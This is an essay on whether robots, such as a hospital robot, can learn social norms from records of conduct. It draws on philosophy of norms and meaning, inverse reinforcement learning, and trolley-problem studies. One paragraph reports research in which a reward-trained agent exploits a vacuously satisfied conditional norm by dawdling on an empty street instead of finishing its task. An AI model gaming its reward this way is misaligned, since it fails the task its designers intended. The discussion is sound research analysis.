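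Tomasello argues that humans can think of themselves as a "we" with shared ways of doing things, and can enforce norms on the group's behalf. Someone who tells a stranger "we queue here" speaks for the group, even if she has lost nothing herself. An animal that attacks a neighbour for stealing its food acts only for itself. Tomasello thinks other apes lack this group-minded attitude. If he is right, and norms require it, then animals that adjust to one another's reactions are not yet responding to norms.

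Andrews and colleagues would reject this step because they refuse to define norms by the psychology behind them. The move from animals to robots has a different weakness. An anthropologist can understand that shells are money on an island without accepting shells herself. This suggests that someone can understand an institutional fact by knowing what other people accept, without belonging to their "we". A robot might also know what people accept. The conclusion is also only about evidence, and Brandl and Esken reached it in 2017, before people could ask a robot who was next and get a sensible explanation. They did not have to weigh that kind of evidence, though it doesn't settle the matter.

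Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2005) sets out more exactly how norms depend on what people think of one another. A rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members

- know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type, and
- prefer to conform to it on condition that they believe two things: that enough others conform, and that enough others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

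Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, adopt a simpler version of Bicchieri's account as a working definition for robotics. On her account, people in two hospitals with identical logs can behave differently tomorrow. Suppose everyone at one hospital waits at the lift only because they believe the others would resent pushing in, and the hospital then publishes a survey in which almost nobody minds. Many people may now stop waiting, although nothing in their past conduct suggested they would.

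To predict the survey's effect, the robot would have to work out what the staff now believe about one another's beliefs. That is mindreading, even if a defender of the sanctions view treats the survey as one more observation. Small children have been found to object to breaches before they can attribute beliefs, so Bicchieri's conditions may describe adults better than they describe norms in general.

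### Inference

The philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, explains meaning through inference. His *Making It Explicit* (1994) compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may sort objects as well as the person does, but it doesn't treat "it's red" as a reason to say "it's coloured", or as ruling out "it's green". In Brandom's account, understanding a claim means knowing what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to make it and what it excludes. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

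A nurse who reports that a patient consented to an injection commits herself to the claim that the patient knew what it was for. She loses her entitlement to the report if the patient turns out to have slept through the explanation. She also can't consistently add that the patient had no choice. A robot that applied the word "consent" to every nod would resemble Brandom's parrot. Brandom doesn't require people to state these inferences, which can be implicit in how they speak and act.

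He also gives an example that poses a problem for learning from sanctions. In an imaginary community, people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The community might beat anyone who enters without one, and an observer could record the beating. Or the offender might lose his right to attend the weekly festival. This punishment changes what he is allowed to do, even if he never wanted to go. Hospitals often punish people in this way. A cleaner who clears away tablets might lose permission to enter patients' rooms alone. The log would show only that she started to go in with a colleague, and a robot would need to understand permissions to recognise this as a sanction.

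Even teaching a machine when a norm applies is hard to do with rewards. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an agent with a rule that applies if pedestrians are present. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent rewarded whenever it satisfies the rule also earns rewards on an empty street. It may learn to dawdle there instead of finishing its journey. The researchers showed that in some scenarios the agent will either ignore the norms or procrastinate like this, whatever rewards they choose. A hospital robot with a similar reward for respecting the lift queue might spend its day in an empty corridor. The result applies to a particular way of rewarding compliance, and the researchers propose a different method for agents that learn from rewards.

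Arnold and Scheutz discuss cases in which an agent knows that a norm applies but still gets it wrong. The agent misses what they call the spirit of the norm, the often unstated considerations that determine how to follow it when circumstances change. A shopper may bring exactly twelve items to a "12 items or less" checkout, each a giant case of bottles. A passenger may offer an elderly man his seat but stay in it. Neither has broken the letter of the rule. People usually respond by rolling their eyes or trusting the person a little less, so a learner gets even weaker feedback than it would for an outright breach. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that norms depend on practices that "hinge on understood references and inferences, not just a behavioral record".

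One of their cases really happened. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot waiting for a traffic light stopped in a curb cut, the short ramp between the pavement and the road, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get across. The inference that the robot needed can be set out as follows:

1. The rule is to wait until the light permits crossing, and the robot is obeying it.
2. The rule exists so that people and vehicles can use the crossing safely.
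3. A person on foot could step up onto the pavement anywhere, but the woman in the wheelchair needs the ramp.
4. By waiting on the ramp, the robot keeps her in the road, which is the kind of danger that the rule is there to prevent.
5. So the robot should move, but only backwards or to the side, because the rule still forbids it to cross.

The robot could have gone on waiting a metre to the left without breaking the rule. It might have learned to do that from a log in which people step aside for wheelchairs, but next time it could be blocking a stretcher, or two men carrying a wardrobe. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, complains that Google Assistant lacks both the norm that it should keep quiet about the weather while its user sleeps and the reason for that norm. A robot that had learned only to clear ramps for wheelchairs would still lack the reason, and might not clear one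 for the stretcher.

Arnold and Scheutz propose that a machine should learn to

- recognise what kind of normative context it is in;
- represent the norms of that context explicitly;
- choose a consistent set of norms to follow when they conflict;
- find the best action that those norms allow.

They illustrate this with requests for directions. People ask for directions in malls, in car parks and by phone, so the situations have no physical feature in common. Someone who knows the way ought to give it, unless, for example, the person asking is a fleeing robber. Arnold and Scheutz say that researchers know how to do only the last of the four tasks. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, attempt part of the second. Their agent learns from expert demonstrations which actions may be obligatory or permitted in each state, and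 must then take the obligatory ones. This would teach a robot to wait at a light, but probably not to get off the ramp unless an expert had demonstrated that too.

The case against learning from data alone is less conclusive than the examples suggest. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether it would take 100, 1000 or more human comparisons of good and bad conduct to convey "show her some respect". That's a fair question, but it doesn't show that no number would be enough. They also allow a machine to represent norms in the numerical form that language models use for text, which brings them closer to Leibo and colleagues than their criticisms imply. Another reason they want explicit norms is that people should be able to question the machine about its norms and correct them. A robot that predicts well could get off the ramp and still be unable to give useful answers to the woman in the wheelchair.

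Singh and Singh (2023) argue in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* that responsible agents must sometimes depart from norms, when following them blindly would lead to worse outcomes. But an agent that infers when to make exceptions can also accept bad reasons for them. Arnold and Scheutz recall a classic sociological study of the excuses delinquents use, such as that nobody got hurt or that a higher loyalty required the act. A visitor who wants the tablets might tell the robot that he is the patient's son and that she asked him to fetch them. A robot that followed the bedside rule rigidly would be safer with this man, but it would also leave the contaminated batch on the tray.

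### Reference

A robot that drew all the right conclusions from the word "consent" would still have to tell whether the woman in front of it was consenting. Diego Marconi's *Lexical Competence* (1997) treats these as separate abilities. Inferential competence connects a word with other words, which lets people define it, find synonyms or draw conclusions. Referential competence connects a word with things, as when someone names what she sees or fetches what another person asks for. Marconi cites patients with brain damage who have lost much of one ability and kept the other.

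A medical lawyer may know that consent given under threat doesn't count and that a patient can withdraw consent at any time, yet misread a frightened patient's nod. An experienced healthcare assistant may read the nod correctly without being able to define consent. A language model that has only processed text could at best resemble the lawyer.

For a word like "consent", though, recognising what the word refers to itself requires inference. A robot can usually recognise a cup by its appearance, but consent has no particular look. A nod may express consent if the patient has understood the question, but not if she nods at everything, so to recognise consent, the robot has to infer what she understood. Better cameras would help it see the nod, but not find out what the nurse had explained an hour earlier.

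Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine, rather than only to the people who read them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries. In the same way, a machine that looked up "consent" might find "agree" and "permit", look those up, and arrive back at "consent".

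Harnad's solution is to ground some elementary words in the ability to sort what the senses pick up, and to build other words out of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. A robot might likewise build "consent" from simpler parts: the patient heard the question, understood it, and freely said yes. A microphone can pick up the yes, but understanding and freedom, like consent, have no characteristic look, so the robot would have to build those words from something else first. The method is much easier to imagine for "queue", where most of the parts are people and places.

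Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), raises a more radical doubt. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to work out which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one. If the questions came from a hospital ethics committee, he could correctly answer that a patient had not consented without knowing the question was about a patient.

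An obvious reply is that robots have cameras and bodies, so, unlike the man, they can connect words with things. Roesler and Bagheri (2021) work on making this connection in *Unsupervised Online Grounding for Social Robots*, and hold that robots need to learn appropriate behaviour by trial and error and by observing interactions. Searle considered the reply in 1980. He imagined the man inside a robot, where some of the incoming characters come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this, and he still understands nothing. Searle adds that anyone who makes the reply concedes his main point by accepting that manipulating symbols is not enough without causal contact with the world.

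Many philosophers answer that the man is only one component, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. But even if Searle is right, his argument matters less at the bedside than it seems to. It would show that a robot could recognise consent perfectly without understanding it, but it gives no reason to expect the robot to recognise consent badly. Cameras and bodies are supposed to remove that practical worry, but they do so only in part. Engineers could train a robot on thousands of videos of nods until it agreed with human raters. If the raters had seen only the videos, they would not have known which patients had understood the question, so the robot could not have learned this from their ratings.

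### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that we can say a good deal about language models without first settling what meaning is. Following the philosopher Huw Price, Leighton separates a sentence's role in inference from its connection with the world. Sentences from language models clearly have a role in inference. If a model produces "The cat is on the mat", people can infer that the cat isn't outside, and they can challenge the claim.

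Leighton compares sentences with maps to explain how they connect with the world. A map of Pittsburgh doesn't change by itself when the city builds a new street. It represents the city because people are entitled to rely on it and correct it when it proves wrong. On this view, "she consents" could be about a patient even if the model that produced it had never sensed one, provided that people treated the sentence as open to challenge and withdrew it when it proved false. Leighton accepts that other theories of meaning require more, such as a causal link to patients or an intention to communicate. But even if the map comparison holds, it suits a model that gives advice better than a robot that acts. People can check a map before they set out, but they would have no time to object if a robot produced "she consents" and picked up the tablets a second later.

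Leighton then distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible agents. A norm-sensitive system tracks norms and adjusts when it violates them. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, treats its claims as its own commitments and answers for them. Leighton considers language models norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model will apologise and correct itself, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton takes this as a sign that the model adjusted its output without taking on a commitment. Longer written reasoning and stored memories don't change Leighton's conclusion, because a system can retrieve what it said last week without feeling any pressure to reconcile it with what it says now.

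Leighton does not make clear how permanent this gap is meant to be. Leighton says that better training will not overcome it, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual, but also says that the analysis concerns current systems and not what artificial systems could ever achieve. A robot that kept its commitments from one day to the next and revised them when they conflicted would meet at least some of the conditions, and Leighton would then have to say whether it lacked anything more than self-awareness. The examples of norm-sensitivity also come from conversation. A model that corrects its answer about a capital city has changed what it says, but this does not show whether it would leave the tablets alone.

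Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doubts that language models have even the competence that Leighton grants them. On this account, a cooperative speaker respects her listener, which means taking the listener's purpose in the conversation properly into account and acting accordingly. Almotahari argues that people who receive such respect in a joint activity owe it in return. People owe no such respect to present-day language models, so the models cannot be showing it to them, and therefore aren't cooperative speakers and can't make genuine assertions. On this view, a robot that said "I left the tablets because she needs them" might be reliable in the way a clock is, but it wouldn't be giving its word as a nurse would.

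Almotahari uses this conclusion to raise doubt about whether the models know what their words mean, but doesn't claim to settle the question. The argument depends on being sure that people owe the models nothing in return. Someone less sure of that could argue instead that, because the models seem cooperative, people may owe them some respect.

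## Why a record of conduct fits many norms

A robot has to work out which norms the people around it follow. If it does this by watching them, it faces a difficulty that philosophers raised about human learners: any record of conduct fits more than one norm.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she used to mean a different function, "quus":

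$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using the word "plus" as before, she should answer 5.

Kripke thinks the suggestion is crazy, but he asks what fact about the woman makes it false, since her past answers don't. She might say that she had a general instruction in mind, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too. She might say that she was always disposed to give the sum. Kripke replies that she has no such disposition for numbers too long for her to take in, whereas there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to apply the sign, as Paul Boghossian writes in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. A disposition is also the wrong sort of fact, because it concerns what she will answer, not what she should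 answer. A porter may be disposed to push into the lift whenever he is late, but that doesn't make pushing in correct.

Brandom uses a similar argument in *Making It Explicit* against the view that norms are just regularities. Any finite stretch of conduct shows many regularities, and whatever someone does next will continue some of them and break others. Calling the act a mistake requires saying which regularity counts, and the conduct alone doesn't settle that. A blog post, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), applies the objection to Brandom's own account. He explains norms by people's attitudes of treating acts as correct or incorrect, so he needs a way to identify those attitudes without already assuming what they are about.

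Kripke's argument is stronger than a critic of behavioural records needs. His sceptic lets the woman inspect everything in her mind as well as her past behaviour. If the sceptic is right, the nurses follow no determinate rules either, and their stated reasons are no better than their conduct, since their words are as open to reinterpretation as their acts. The robot's problem is more modest, because the staff presumably do follow some rule at the lift and the question is only whether the robot can identify it from what they do.

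### Sixty-four rules for one lift

Suppose the robot logs every occasion on which a porter with a trolley meets one other person at the lift. It records whether the porter yields, along with four yes-or-no features:

- the other person got there first;
- the other person is a visitor, not a member of staff;
- the trolley is loaded;
- it is night.

Four features give $2^4 = 16$ possible situations. A rule assigns "yield" or "do not yield" to each of them, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. The log covers all eight daytime situations. At night no visitors come and the porters only move loaded trolleys, so the log covers only two of the eight night situations. In all ten, the porters yielded if the other person was there first and otherwise went ahead. Each situation in the log rules out half of the remaining rules, which leaves $2^{16-10} = 2^6 = 64$ rules that fit the log perfectly.

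One of the 64 is "yield to whoever came first". Another is the same except that the robot never yields to visitors at night. Under a third, the robot always yields at night if the trolley is empty. No entry in the log conflicts with any of them, even if the log contains ten thousand trips. They differ on what the robot should do when the hospital calls a man in at three in the morning to see his dying mother, and he reaches the lift just before the robot.

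Recording more features increases the number of rules that fit the log. If the robot also recorded whether a third person was watching, there would be 32 possible situations. If someone had been watching in all ten logged situations, 22 would remain open, and more than four million rules would fit.

Suppose a porter says he waited because "they were here before us." If he means that arriving first entitles someone to go first, this settles the three open situations in which the other person was there first. That leaves $2^3 = 8$ rules, which differ only over people who arrive after the porter. If he means that only the order of arrival matters, one rule is left. A robot that understands and believes him learns which feature to attend to, which it could not learn from thousands more trips of the usual kind.

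The count of 64 holds only if the porters never broke their own rule. If they might have broken it in at most one of the ten logged situations, the number rises to $64 \times 11 = 704$. If they might have broken it in any number of them, all 65,536 rules fit, because any entry that conflicts with a rule can be counted as a lapse. To find the rule, the robot would need to know which entries were lapses, but it could tell that only if it already knew the rule.

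### Wants and the failure to act on them

Machine learning researchers have studied a mathematical version of this circle. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's aims from its actions. They represent those aims as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what such methods can infer about people who often fail to act on their aims.

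They describe a person's conduct as a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation. It results from applying a planner $p$ to a reward $R$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner is everything that turns what the person wants into what he does, including his biases and forgetfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the complete policy $\pi$, so it can predict everything the porter will ever do. Every possible reward is still compatible with his conduct, because for any reward $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$.

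Three "degenerate" pairs explain any conduct. In the table, $R_\pi$ gives a reward of 1 for whatever the porter actually does and 0 for anything else.

| Pair | The porter's aims | How he chooses | What a robot serving those aims could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | He wants nothing | He would act like this whatever he wanted | Anything |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | He wants to do exactly what he does | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Only what he does, lapses included |
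| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | He wants to avoid exactly what he does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything he would not do |

A further pair reverses a sensible explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the sensible explanation is that the porter wants people to board in turn and usually manages it. The reversed explanation, that he wants them to board out of turn and usually fails, predicts exactly the same conduct.

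The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, which are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
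3. A sensible pair contains more than the policy does, since it also settles which acts are lapses and how serious they are. People disagree about this, and even one person's answers can shift with the order of the questions. So the sensible pair is probably more complex.
4. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the third step is a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short. But the fourth step doesn't depend on the third. Even if sensible explanations were simple, we could not use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

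They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, which it can't get from observation alone. They connect this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

An appendix illustrates the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. Although he probably doesn't, he has been betting as if he does, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he will win. These two aims are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Reading her decision procedure might show which aim she has, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But Armstrong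 and Mindermann point out that this works only if the names in the procedure mean what they seem to mean, which is Harnad's symbol grounding problem again.

None of this would matter if the robot only had to copy the porter. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a comparison with physics, where a physicist can use either of two theories that make the same predictions. But a robot meant to help the porter, or to do what he thinks he ought to do, can't treat its explanations of his behaviour as interchangeable. On the morning he pushes in, it has to decide whether the rule has an exception or he has broken it.

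### How much of a reward conduct reveals

Most methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming a particular planner. They suppose that people always take the best action, or that they take better actions more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a learner can infer under the standard assumptions. If people choose in one of the two standard noisy ways, every reward that fits their conduct ranks all possible policies as the true reward does, provided the environment stays the same. If people always take the best action, the learner can still identify the best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest.

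The true reward itself remains out of reach. A learner can't distinguish a reward $R$ from

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the rate at which the agent discounts the future. $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. In effect, the porter receives a bonus for entering the lift lobby and pays it back when he leaves. After discounting, the two cancel exactly, so he behaves as he would have done without them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also vary freely wherever the observed conduct never goes, which is the counterpart of the six situations missing from the lift log.

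Changing the environment causes more trouble. Suppose the north lift arrives empty half the time and crowded half the time. One porter values any ride in it at 1. Another values an empty ride at 2 and a crowded one at 0. Both expect 1 on average, so they choose the lift equally often. If the hospital extends its visiting hours and the lift is nearly always crowded, the first porter will keep using it and the second will stop. A robot that had watched them only under the old hours couldn't have told them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that however slightly the environment's dynamics change, two rewards that fit the old conduct can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows. They also find that a small error in the learner's assumptions about how the environment works, or how much people discount the future, can lead to very large errors in the reward it infers.

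These are worst cases, and extra information can rule them out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that watching people in several environments guarantees successful transfer if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. A learner can also assume that the reward has a simple structure, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes, or settle for less than the exact reward. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning, rather than assuming that the person being watched already acts well. They prove guarantees for some methods, along with impossibility results.

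*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic. It presents a statistical model of social motives and concludes that an observer can work out a person's values from their choices, in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model already specifies how values lead to choices. But it suggests that a learner with good assumptions about people can infer much about their values from their behaviour.

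### Evidence for norms, and its gaps

Even a reward function recovered perfectly from behaviour would not be a norm. Malle and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, for the objection that inverse reinforcement learning can't by itself distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community. A porter may wait at the lift because it is someone else's turn or because his back hurts and he wants to rest. A reward function could assign waiting the same high value in both cases. If he waits because of the norm, he should keep waiting when his back is better.

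Malle and colleagues add that the method can't separate norms that hold for everyone from those that hold only for some people. In a classroom, it would infer that the teacher breaks the rules that the students follow. It could make the same mistake at the bedside, where the log may contain hundreds of entries in which nurses take tablets away because a doctor has changed the dose, and none in which a cleaner does. The robot would have to determine whether the rules for nurses or for cleaners apply to it.

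They sort the evidence from which people learn norms into four kinds, each of which has gaps.

Explicit instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm. A remark such as "everybody here is making a donation" also indicates how common the behaviour is. But few norms appear on signs, and people seldom state them aloud.

Patterns of behaviour show what people do, so they are good evidence for norms that require something. They are poor evidence for prohibitions, because obeying one usually leaves nothing to observe. If nobody steals tablets for a year, the record looks much the same whether people obeyed a norm or never thought of stealing. Patterns also don't separate norms from desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queueing is a norm. Uniformity can help tell the two apart, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in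 many different ways.

The consequences of behaviour are a better clue to whether people are following a norm. Everyone at the ice cream stand would rather order at once, so waiting is a disadvantage to them, and people who accept a disadvantage that benefits others are often following a norm. People rarely take someone else's ice cream, and doing so visibly harms that person, which suggests that a norm forbids it.

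Approval and disapproval can reveal a norm at once, as when someone scolds a queue-jumper, and stronger disapproval suggests a stronger norm. But people rarely praise others for ordinary compliance, such as standing in line, and praise for not doing something is rarer still. Disapproval is also less frequent in communities that follow their norms well, which are the communities where one would want to train a robot.

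The clue from consequences is the most useful of these for separating norms from desires, but it depends on knowing what people would have preferred. An observer who sees only the queue can't rule out that its members enjoy queueing, which is close to the reversed explanation. Malle and colleagues therefore think a robot would have to infer people's goals and compare what they did with what they could have done. In 2019 they knew of no algorithm that could do this. A current language model could easily guess that people at an ice cream stand would rather not wait, but it has presumably learned this from text in which people complain about queues.

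### Learning norms as explicit rules

They also complain that most learning methods produce no representation of a norm. A robot trained this way can report which action is best in a situation, but it can't identify whether the reason is a norm, a habit or the layout of the building. It also can't recognise that two norms conflict. Malle and colleagues describe algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and express them as formulas in temporal logic, which can include conditions such as "never" and "until". For example, a formula could forbid the robot to remove medicine until a nurse has agreed. When norms conflict, the algorithms minimise the total penalty for violations, which is higher for more important norms and longer violations. Blocking the lift doors for a second would carry a smaller penalty than blocking them for ten minutes.

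Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns rules about property while people are using it. They tested it in simulation and on a Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms. People tell the robot whether it may do something to a particular object, and it searches for a general rule that covers the forbidden cases and as few of the permitted ones as possible. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time. One possible result is a rule against throwing away anything that somebody owns. The robot is often unsure who owns what, so it works with probabilities. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it treats throwing the wallet away as forbidden with a probability of 0.75, and refuses if that exceeds a threshold set by the user. It can also infer from being stopped from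 throwing an object away that the object probably has an owner.

In an example from Tan and colleagues, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Silently pushing the robot's arm away would have conveyed only the prohibition.

An explicit rule can still be wrong, though people can question and correct it. The robot's vocabulary also includes colours and locations. If Casey owned only red things, and nobody else owned anything red, "don't throw away red things" would fit the examples as well as a rule about Casey's property. The designers also supplied the concept of ownership, so the robot did not have to discover it. At the lift, an algorithm of this kind would still have to choose among the 64 rules, but it could show the porters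 which one it had chosen.

### Whether the replies rescue the record

People also learn norms from finite evidence, and they mostly learn the same ones. A new porter doesn't consider 64 rules before deciding that order of arrival is what matters. An argument that implies such learning is impossible must be wrong somewhere.

The reply is largely right about the lift rules. Choosing between "yield to whoever came first" and the same rule with an exception for visitors at night is ordinary generalisation. A preference for simple rules leads the robot to the first, which gives the man visiting his mother his turn. This preference can fail, and in experiments, models trained on the same conduct have generalised differently. But the staff can see what the robot does the first time a visitor comes at night and correct it. A defender of the record can fairly say that all learning needs some expectations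 of this sort, even learning how long the lift takes.

The planner and the reward are harder to infer, because no later observation distinguishes a sensible explanation from its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people manage because they share assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from observation. Nobody seriously considers that a porter who waits every day is trying to push in and failing. Designers could easily build in the assumption that people usually do what they are trying to do, but the robot can't learn it from conduct alone. The assumption also doesn't settle harder cases. If the porters push in on one morning out of five, the robot needs to know whether this is a common lapse or an accepted exception.

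Sanctions help a robot tell which conduct breaks a rule. If people mutter when a porter pushes in, he has probably broken one, and if they stand aside for him, he probably hasn't. But sanctions are also conduct, and people can direct them at the wrong things. A visitor who scolds the resuscitation team for jumping the queue is mistaken about the norm, and a robot that counted every complaint as correct would learn the mistake. The robot can usually go by the majority if it assumes that people mostly punish what they think is wrong. That assumption is modest and usually true, but in a hospital where the staff habitually humiliate anyone who reports an error, it would lead the robot to conclude that reporting errors is wrong.

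Language helps most, as the porter's sentence showed. But counting speech as one more kind of conduct would not rescue the record, because Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already covers everything a person does, and their proof does not exclude talking. If a robot treats "they were here before us" merely as a sound that porters make at lifts, it has one more regularity to explain, and every reward still fits. The sentence narrows the options only if the robot takes it as a mostly sincere statement about lifts and people, which requires knowing what the words refer to and what follows from them.

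*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general limit on passive records. Two hospitals could have logs that look the same however long anyone kept them, even though a robot at the lift at three in the morning should yield in one and go ahead in the other. Whatever procedure the robot applies to the log, it will yield with the same probability in both. Its chances of being right in the two hospitals therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind would not change this. A reliable statement of what people prefer, an intervention, or a justified assumption about which possibilities to consider can distinguish the hospitals.

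The replies therefore defend a good deal of learning from conduct, but they add something to it. Someone who thinks a robot needs only to predict conduct and sanctions can accept this without much difficulty, since the additions are modest and a robot could start with them. The concession weakens that view more at the bedside, where the robot can't safely experiment. It can ask a nurse about the tablets, but if she says that the patient needs them and can't object, it has to understand her answer.

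## What people do, what they approve and what is right

Even if the hospital robot can correctly identify the rule behind each entry in its log and which entries were lapses, its designers still have to decide which part of the record it should copy. Nearly all hospital staff agree that they should clean their hands before touching a patient, yet busy staff often skip it. If they clean their hands on six bedside visits out of ten, a robot that copied their conduct would clean its gripper just as often, while one that copied their judgement would clean it every time.

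Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren gave psychologists terms for this difference in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. "Norm" has a looser meaning in these terms than in "social norm".

Cialdini later tested messages based on the two kinds of norm in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking fossilised wood. His team left marked pieces along the paths and varied the signs. Visitors took about 8% of the pieces when they read that many earlier visitors had taken wood, and less than 2% when they read a request not to take any.

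Neither what people do nor what they approve of settles what is justified. Where medical staff humiliate anyone who reports an error, keeping quiet is both common and approved, and patients are harmed as a result.

### How far conduct departs from judgement

People know they should clean their hands but sometimes fail to do it. They disagree, however, about what is right in the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted this problem in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*.

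Students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten imaginary dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas, then read a description of the laboratory and said whether they would press the button.

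Among students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would leave the button alone, but 16% of those who faced the mice did so. The ratings predicted what students said they would do in the written version, but Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link between the ratings and what students did in the laboratory. The ratings did predict how much the laboratory students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

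The first result is more striking, but it is weaker evidence about moral verdicts. Students asked "Would you press the button?" were predicting their own behaviour, and a student could predict that she would press it while thinking it wrong. The ratings were verdicts, so the test of whether judgement matches conduct is whether the ratings were associated with pressing the button. The study found no association, but the absence of one is hard to establish with 192 people, most of whom made the same choice.

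The experiment has other weaknesses. The victims were mice, the researchers didn't register their analysis plan in advance, and the students who faced the cages were on average 55% certain that no shock would come. Leaving out the most sceptical didn't change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they had already compared imaginary and real choices of this kind. Other critics found that the ratings didn't predict the written answers significantly better than they predicted the real choices. In reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study had too few participants to test for that difference and called it "far from conclusive".

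Later experiments found more of a connection between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock or give it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, though Bostyn himself calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

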